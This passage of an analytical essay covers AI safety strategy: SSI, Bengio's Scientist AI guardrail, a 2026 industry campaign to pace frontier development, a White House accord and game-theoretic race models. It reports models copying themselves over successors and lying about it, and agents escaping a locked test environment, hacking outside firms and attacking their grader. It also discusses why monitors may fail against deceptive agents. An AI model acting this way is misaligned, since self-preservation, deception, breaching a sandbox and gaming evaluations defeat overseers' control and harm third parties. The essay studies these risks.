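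A month later Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They said they would build only a safe superintelligence and release no products before it. Sutskever told reporters that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the moderation of offensive content (GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*).

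A company that sells a chatbot has to match its rivals' releases every few months to keep its customers. Each release occupies staff who could be studying safety, and delaying one loses money. SSI hoped to avoid these pressures by having no customers. Its founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and said that their investors and business model were aligned with the goal of building safe superintelligence, according to Fortune (2024). The Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* adds that they meant to protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

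Safe Superintelligence's founders still planned to improve capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of capabilities, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Giving up products removes one reason to hurry, but a company may still hurry because it wants to reach superintelligence before its rivals.

Investors put billions of dollars into SSI although it had nothing to sell. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion more in the spring of 2025, at a valuation of about $30 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took a large stake. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects the money to multiply its computing power by ten within a year. Press reports put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), which adds that SSI had already raised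 $7 billion before the deal. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion as the total raised by a month after the deal, so the true total is between $7 billion and $12 billion.

Sutskever has resisted commercial pressure better than most of the founders in this history. By August 2026 SSI had gone more than two years without a product or revenue, while OpenAI's 2019 plan to put off earning a return had lasted only months. In 2025 Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI, though Gross then left to join Meta (*Safe Superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry).

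But the pressure may only have moved from customers to investors. People who bought shares at a $30 billion valuation can profit only if SSI succeeds, sells a product or is acquired. Globes reports, without naming its sources, that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. It also suggests that Nvidia would get its money back by selling processors to SSI. That August, one investor, Gavin Baker, said SSI's first model was about to appear. There seem to be no public reports of a launch since.

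Sutskever has become less sure about going straight to superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it was like and prepare. This is close to Altman's argument for iterative deployment. The change is sensible, because a company that releases nothing until it has built a superintelligence has to get its safety methods right the first time. But if SSI sells models along the way, it will face the product cycles it was founded to avoid.

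SSI's secrecy is another problem. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) notes that SSI had published no research in its first two years. Rivals therefore can't copy its precautions, and outsiders can't tell whether its safety work has stayed ahead of its capabilities, as it promised. But rivals can see SSI's money and chips, which give them reasons to speed up.

### A scientist instead of an actor

Bengio's objection stems from how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate people by predicting the next word in a huge amount of human writing. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which teaches it to please them. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compares this to training an actor. He thinks this training can give a model goals that nobody chose, such as avoiding being replaced, and that the model may deceive people to achieve them.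 In experiments, models have tried to copy themselves over their intended successors and then lied about it.

Bengio would rather train an AI that works like a scientist or a psychologist, trying to explain what people do without copying it. Suppose a job applicant tells an interviewer "I agree with you." Today's models learn that this is the kind of thing applicants say. Bengio's proposed system, Scientist AI, would record only that the applicant said it and would look for the most likely explanation, which might be that he agrees or that he wants the job.

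*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview with Bengio, describes the training in more detail. Developers could use mostly the same text as they do now but would sort it into two kinds. Most of it would count as statements that somebody made, and a smaller part, such as mathematical proofs, program output and scientific measurements, would count as fact. The system would use the facts to work out which of the other statements were true. If thousands of people wrote that the Earth is flat, it should conclude that they share a false belief.

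The finished system would take a claim in plain language and estimate the probability that it is true, along with how reliable that estimate is. It would make predictions without having goals or any stake in the answer.

Its first use would be as a guardrail on other companies' AI agents, systems that take actions on their own. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the chance of serious harm and allow the action only if

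P(serious harm | action, situation) < limit

Judging whether an action is dangerous requires understanding the world, but not wanting anything. Bengio compares the agent to a prisoner who may be deceptive and the guardrail to a guard who must not be. Companies already use monitors of this kind, but he thinks weak ones will fail against strong agents, and that strong ones built like today's models might themselves be deceptive.

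The limit would have to be extremely strict. If it were one in a million and agents took a billion actions a day, the guardrail could allow up to a thousand serious harms a day. Most actions would be much safer than the limit, but the predictor would still have to be very accurate about very unlikely events, which are the hardest to test it on.

### From predictor to agent

Until recently the main practical objection was that customers want agents, and Scientist AI was not one. Bengio has since extended the design. The same predictor could estimate

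P(goal achieved and no serious harm | action, situation)

for each action open to it, and a simple program could then choose one that scores well. The goal would come from the user, and Bengio believes he can prove that such an agent would be very unlikely to do harm of its own accord. He had not yet published the mathematics when he gave the interview in April 2026. The proof depends on conditions about how developers train the system, and it does not cover people who deliberately use it to do harm.

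The extension weakens the original argument, which was that a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone. It also creates a technical problem. An agent that compares thousands of possible actions will tend to pick those that its predictor has overrated, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Bengio proposes using one model as both agent and guardrail, so that developers never train an agent to get past a separate guard. But a mistake in the model could then affect both the plan and the check on it.

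### Public money, and two objections

LawZero began in June 2025 with US$30 million from donors and had raised over US$35 million by August, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia on the same day that Nvidia's investment in SSI became public (LawZero, 2026).

In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero a much larger sum, C$300 million, to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) describes the money as secured, but LawZero (2026) calls it a commitment of "up to" that amount.

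LawZero says it is a non-profit so that neither markets nor governments can put pressure on it. Public funding protects it from shareholders, but the Canadian and German governments have their own aims. Canada's AI minister welcomed the project as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents work with LawZero as part of an effort to depend less on foreign technology. Governments with those aims may lose patience with a laboratory that produces only a guardrail.

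Critics say Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Training a full-scale version from scratch would cost billions of dollars, several times what LawZero has, and the leading companies are improving their own models quickly. Bengio replies that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, and that it would be foolish to rely only on patching current systems. This is a good reason to fund the research, though it may still finish too late.

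LawZero could move faster by retraining existing open models, which anyone can download, to behave more like Scientist AI. But this would give up the mathematical guarantees, so the version most likely to be ready in time would also have the weakest evidence that it is safe.

It might also speed up the companies it is meant to make safer. Bengio expects that a system trained to find the causes of things would cope better with unfamiliar situations, and so might be more capable than today's models. If he is right, any company could use the training method without the guardrail. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that the method promised better models, since the companies would presumably be investing in it if it did. Bengio thinks they are too busy keeping up with one another to try it.

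Even a guardrail that worked as intended could speed up the race, because companies would feel able to release agents they now hold back. That would be worthwhile if the guardrail removed more danger than the extra speed added. OpenAI and DeepMind's method for training models on human judgements similarly made chatbots both better behaved and good enough to sell.

### What each founder still has to assume

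The three laboratories rely on the five premises of the case for building to different degrees.

| Premise | xAI | SSI | LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It is coming anyway** | Needed | Needed | Needed in a weaker form: others will keep building dangerous agents |
| **It matters who builds it** | Needed | Needed | Not needed if others can use the method |
| **We would be more careful** | Needed, and contradicted by its record | Needed, but outsiders can't check | Replaced by a claim that the method is safer, which outsiders could test |
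| **Leading brings influence** | Needed | Needs to be first, since it shares nothing for rivals to copy | Needs companies or governments to adopt its method |
| **Our entry doesn't make others faster or more reckless** | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Bengio still relies on the first premise. In his 2025 talk, he said people were very unlikely to stop AI from becoming more capable, though he hoped they would. He therefore concentrates on AI systems' intentions rather than their capabilities.

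LawZero's great advantage is that it could reduce the risk without leading. In the break-even condition, xAI and SSI reduce the risk mainly by leading, so they need a high q. LawZero could reduce r1, the risk when a rival leads, by giving the rival a better guardrail. As long as it does only that, it is closer to building defences than to building the dangerous technology, and a founder who had misjudged his own character would do much less damage.

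In an October letter to AI company staff (Bengio 2026), Bengio rejects the companies' claims that they must beat China or one another. He also writes that LawZero has a plan to secure "billions more" and is running its own race, "to avoid catastrophic loss of control". In the interview he suggested that countries such as Canada and Britain might overtake the leading laboratories by specialising in safety. If LawZero used the money to build a frontier agent for these countries, it would need premises that it doesn't need now, starting with the belief that it matters who builds the agent.

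## AI companies ask to be slowed down together

Musk, Sutskever and Bengio each responded to the race by founding another laboratory. In 2026, many people at the existing companies instead asked governments to slow all the companies down together.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to explicitly call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In an essay days later, Amodei asked for a law requiring companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

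Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's call for a pause was a sales pitch. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before the call. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

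Then, on 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers.

### The employees' letter

A week later, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

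Pacing means slowing AI's improvement, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing in case it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to start pacing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

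In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz defends asking early. He argues that if nobody prepares for cooperation, the companies will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to coordinate in a much worse way. Frisch and Peierls gave a similar reason in 1940 for starting on a bomb without waiting for proof of a German bomb.

Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally be an assurance game. We can't tell which from the letter, because in both games everyone does better if all hold back than if all race. Even a company that planned to cheat on a voluntary agreement would have reason to ask for a rule that nobody could break. The difference would appear only if the companies made a voluntary agreement and had the chance to cheat on it.

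### Amodei's three steps

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and said that the companies must slow down now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

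Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them to learn how to control stronger ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger.

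He has a point about the research, but governments could have used the time to train inspectors, settle the legal questions and begin talks with China without waiting for stronger models. His 2026 plan depended on all of these, and most of the work was still to be done.

The plan has three steps, each aimed at a different reason why a company can't simply agree with its rivals to slow down.

**Embedded evaluators.** A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. Amodei wants each frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company was keeping its promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. An outsider who tests only released models can't tell whether a company is already using a stronger one internally. Bank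 regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks for similar reasons.

Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve. But competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from colluding at their customers' expense. Amodei says that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The government could permit an agreement or pass a law that makes one unnecessary.

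American rules would not bind Chinese companies, so Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips.

Axios reported in December that Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all backed the September call. Their agreement is notable because Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI partly to keep Hassabis's lab from building AGI first. But backing the call did not require any of them to slow down unless the others did.

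| Obstacle | Amodei's remedy | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals might cheat unseen** | Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic; six companies have promised to hire outside auditors |
| **Antitrust law, and companies that refuse to join** | Government-backed limits | No law or agreed limit |
| **Rivals abroad** | Talks with China | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

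### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name Trump prefers for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

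1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it hacks into systems it shouldn't
2. an internal team that checks the controls
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal obligations. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

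It also doesn't limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. The slowdown campaign had started from nearly the opposite claim, that no company could manage the danger alone.

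Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Trump has since set up a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The commission enforces antitrust law, so the companies now at least have a regular way to ask its chairman what they may agree on. In October the task force told the companies to report incidents of models misbehaving, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

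*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By the end of that month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The deadlines are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

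The auditors are a weaker version of Amodei's evaluators. They will report whether a company's controls work as the company intended, which could help executives who don't already know. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know how strong the company's next model will be and when the company will start building it, and the accord doesn't require anyone to share either.

### The November proposals

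On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a law. He wants companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also let the government block risky training and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

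Amodei also described steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. It had already begun working with embedded evaluators. To improve security and alignment, it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable.

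Fourteen days is less than a quarter of even the shortest wait he proposes for everyone. A company in a collective action problem would be expected to act this way, doing a little on its own and offering to do much more if its rivals must too. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on AI, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not think Anthropic had given up much.

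### How much time the proposals would buy

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Delaying Anthropic's large training run by six weeks postpones the date on which some company first builds a dangerous system by only a few days. This is because the delay stops only one activity at one company. Anthropic's researchers can go on testing ideas on smaller models, with help from the models they already have, and use what they learn when the large run starts. Anthropic's rivals don't have to stop anything.

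A wait before internal use would do more, because it would apply to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts Amodei's proposal into the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

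Suppose, for example, that each new model lets researchers work one and a half times as fast as the last one did. If they have to wait 60 days to use a new model, they still get through work that would have taken 40 days with it, so the wait delays them by 20 days. Over six such models on the way to superintelligence, they lose 120 days. They lose less time in each wait if the improvement from one model to the next is smaller.

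| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay to what |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's six-week training delay** | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| **14-day wait before internal use** | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| **60-day wait before internal use** | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| **15% cap on computing for capabilities research** | About a year | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

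These forecasts come from one group, and they could be badly wrong if AI speeds up research less than the group expects. The rows are only roughly comparable because their milestones differ. But the extra time they forecast is far less than Amodei's own goal. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and even the 60-day wait would provide only about four months.

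The last row comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). It proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. From January 2027, companies could use only 15% of it to make AI more capable, and the rest would go to things like serving customers and safety research. In the paper's illustration of a company today, capabilities research takes 64%. Companies might accept this more easily than a pause, because they could keep selling and would even have more computing power for serving customers. Larsen and Dean think a year of this would probably not be enough, and would use that year to negotiate something more durable.

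OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested a different limit, based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so developers could agree not to go below a certain level until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki admits that companies would find it hard to compare their figures, and that the measure misses improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the limit. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that predicted ordinary text badly because it never used the letter Z. They would still welcome such a limit alongside other measures.

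Some critics think arguing over the length of the wait misses the point. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop rather than slow down, had compared the September plan to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he had been too generous and should have said 85.

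Lifland also wants a pause, mainly because of China. He thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He therefore thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China turned out to be determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

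If the United States slowed its own AI development, it might lose less of its lead over China than one would expect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and might steal the models or the methods behind them. With weaker American models to copy, they would improve more slowly. The effect is largest while China is behind and relies on copying. It would not slow a Chinese company that could make the same advances itself.

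### Safety rule or cartel?

Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei had anticipated the charge in September, writing that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture.

The criticism is hard to dismiss because a sound pacing agreement, like a cartel, would let the leading companies keep their places. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes it possible for them to accept an agreement, but a company with a comfortable lead would also want one, whatever it thought about safety.

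The plan's details can help tell the two apart. Embedded evaluators and a wait after each new frontier model would mainly burden the companies that ask for them, since few others train such models. The government could also use its power to block training against Anthropic. These parts do not look like capture. The draft federal bill that leaked in October is better evidence for Sacks's charge, because it would have overridden so much state law. Parekh (2026) describes the approach that followed in November as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", which would leave states free to add stricter rules. If that description is right, Anthropic has dropped the part of its proposal that most resembled capture.

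Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues for, his opening claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. How much slowing is enough depends on whether that claim is true. A few extra months of careful work could matter a great deal if companies already know roughly how to make AI safe, but they may need years if they don't.

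### What building gave them, and what it didn't

The campaign is a good test of the fourth premise of the case for building, which is that being among the leaders brings influence. In 2023, many prominent people outside the companies called for a six-month pause, but neither the companies nor the government acted. In July 2026, the builders published a letter, and by the end of September their leaders were meeting with the President.

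But they may have gained access more because of the summer's accidents than because of their standing. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, which the builders' own models had caused. A government facing the same incidents would have had to talk to the companies even if none of their leaders had worried about safety.

The builders got a meeting, but they didn't get what they asked for. Trump had vowed not to "stifle" AI, and the document he gave them to sign left out pacing. The government wanted their work but ignored their advice, as it had with the physicists who tried to limit the use of the atomic bomb in 1945.

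Those physicists had finished the bomb by the time they petitioned Truman, but the AI companies still need their employees to build the next model. If more than a thousand of them refused to work on it, that would be much harder to ignore than a letter. They may not keep this power, though, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code and the letter was about automating the rest of the work.

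People who oppose the technology have asked for much more. Team Human, a public campaign launched that autumn, demands an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

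The bill is a more complete answer to the collective action problem among American companies than anything the builders have obtained. It would bind all of them, including any that did not want to slow down, without requiring an agreement that might break antitrust law. It has the same gap as Amodei's outline on China. It also has not become law, so the opponents have so far had no more influence on the pace of AI than the builders have.

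The two sides are closer on recursive self-improvement. In November Casar told Reason that a narrower ban on it was a priority for the next Congress, while Amodei wants a speed limit to keep it from getting out of control. A ban is very different from a wait of two or three months, but either would require the government to find out how companies use AI in their own research, which would take something like embedded evaluators. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto whatever they pass, and he has so far preferred to let the companies police themselves.

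## What race models say about one more careful builder

The companies asking for a shared speed limit say that competition stops any one of them from slowing down alone. Researchers have studied this pressure with simplified games in which each developer chooses how careful to be. The games are also relevant to the earlier decision of whether a careful person should start another company. In the break-even condition, the answer depends heavily on how rivals react.

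### A third team

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

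A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. When e is 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But one time in n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

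s = μ/(n·e), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, two teams both choose complete safety, so there is no risk of disaster. If a third team joins, all three choose a safety level of s = 2/3, and the risk rises to 33%. Enmity would have to fall from 1/2 to 1/3 to bring the risk back to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

They also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With the same values of μ and e, the risk of disaster is 56% when two teams each know only their own capability, because a team takes more risks if it knows it is weak. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk is 42%, because a leader cuts corners when a rival is close behind. Adding a third team raises these figures to 63% and 53%. Extra teams can reduce the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and capability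 matters much more than haste.

### A newcomer that never cuts corners

All the teams in this model have the same values, so the newcomer is no more careful than the others. Someone who founds a company in order to be more careful than its rivals would object that the model leaves out this difference.

The model can be extended to include such a company, though Armstrong and colleagues do not do this. Suppose the newcomer always chooses complete safety, has the same range of capability as the others, and is no more welcome as a winner. The other teams then choose their best response, again without knowing anyone's capability. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the results are:

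| Ordinary teams already racing | Risk before entry | Risk if an ordinary team joins | Risk if a perfectly careful team joins | Careful team's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 12% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 32% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 49% | under 1% |

Adding a perfectly careful team to a race between two safe teams makes the world more dangerous, even though the newcomer takes no risks. The other two become less likely to win, so they have less to lose by cutting corners. If the other teams are already reckless, the careful team reduces the danger slightly, but it almost never wins.

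A careful team does far more good by replacing another team than by joining the race as an extra competitor. If one of three ordinary teams becomes perfectly careful, the risk falls from 33% to 12%, partly because the other two also become safer. George could have done this, but a founder adds a competitor instead. The exact figures depend on the invented values, and an unusually talented newcomer would win more often and do more good.

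### When good values make no difference

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets the players differ in how much they want to win. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone.

The chance of catastrophe depends only on the least careful player. A more careful player lowers its own chance of winning without making the world safer, so all the players end up equally lax. The player that most wants to win determines how much caution the group can sustain. A company might care much more about safety than its rivals and still behave exactly as they do.

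Polborn's result on the number of developers is more encouraging for a newcomer. A single developer would be fairly careful, two are the worst case, and more than two are usually safer. In one of his examples, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and a small advantage in strength usually decides who wins. The chance of catastrophe is 42% with two developers, 39% with three and 21% with ten. The risk falls because, with many rivals, a developer that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins.

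The two models give different results because they differ on who can cause the disaster. In the older model, by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, so a team with more rivals has less to lose by being careless. In Polborn's, a careless player can destroy everyone without winning. Polborn's assumption fits a technology that several companies build at about the same time, while the older model's fits a contest that ends when somebody finishes.

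Polborn later worked on a model of that second kind. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Adding firms increases both speed and risk. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more money reduces the risk when there are few firms but increases it when there are many.

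This model also produces the result most favorable to careful builders. If one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its rivals slow down too, and a public project that puts safety first can have the same effect. Anthropic's promise to pause was roughly this kind of commitment, but the company withdrew it.

Economists also don't always find too many entrants. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may release AI too early in order to be first, but may also wait for their rivals' experiments to reveal the dangers.

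### Safe or unsafe, round after round

Developers make many decisions during a race and can watch one another. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a series of rounds in which each team works safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is cheaper and k times as fast, but a team that always works unsafely loses all its gains with probability p.

Consider a short race in which the final prize matters much more than any income along the way. Two unsafe teams reach the prize k times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both would therefore do better by being safe if (1 − p)·k is less than 1, which means

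p > 1 − 1/k

But a safe team that meets an unsafe one loses the prize. If teams tend to copy whoever is doing well, safety spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3k)

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, unsafe development takes over, even though the teams would all be better off if everyone were safe. Above 78%, being safe is in each team's own interest. Adding teams widens the range in which private and shared interests conflict, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones.

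Han and colleagues conclude that unsafe development is better for everyone when the risk of disaster is below 33%, but they count only the teams in the race. They also extend the model so that a disaster harms other teams besides the one that caused it, but this still leaves out the public. If the public could be hurt too, society would want precautions at much lower levels of risk.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, used the same game to study something like Anthropic's race to the top. They simulated networks in which a few developers compete with many others, while most compete with only a few. When they made the best-connected developers always work safely, many of the others followed and unsafe development fell sharply in short races where private and shared interests conflicted. Giving the developers committed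 to safety extra money or speed did not help when there were too few of them.

So a careful developer can change the behaviour of others if it is influential enough. But the developers who did so in the simulations were already at the centre of the network, not newcomers. The networks also had up to about a thousand members, whereas only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI.

### What people did when they played

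In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a similar game online. Each participant ran a company in a race against one rival. In each round, safe development moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did.

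The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, or the two split it if they were level. A winner that had developed unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development. Players could see their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk.

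The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, 44% of them from South Africa. They had registered two main predictions in advance: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. Neither turned out to be true. The researchers added the 10% group later, and people in it did choose unsafe development somewhat more often. (One caption states the reverse, but the statistics and the discussion agree on this.)

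The finding in the title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. People who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

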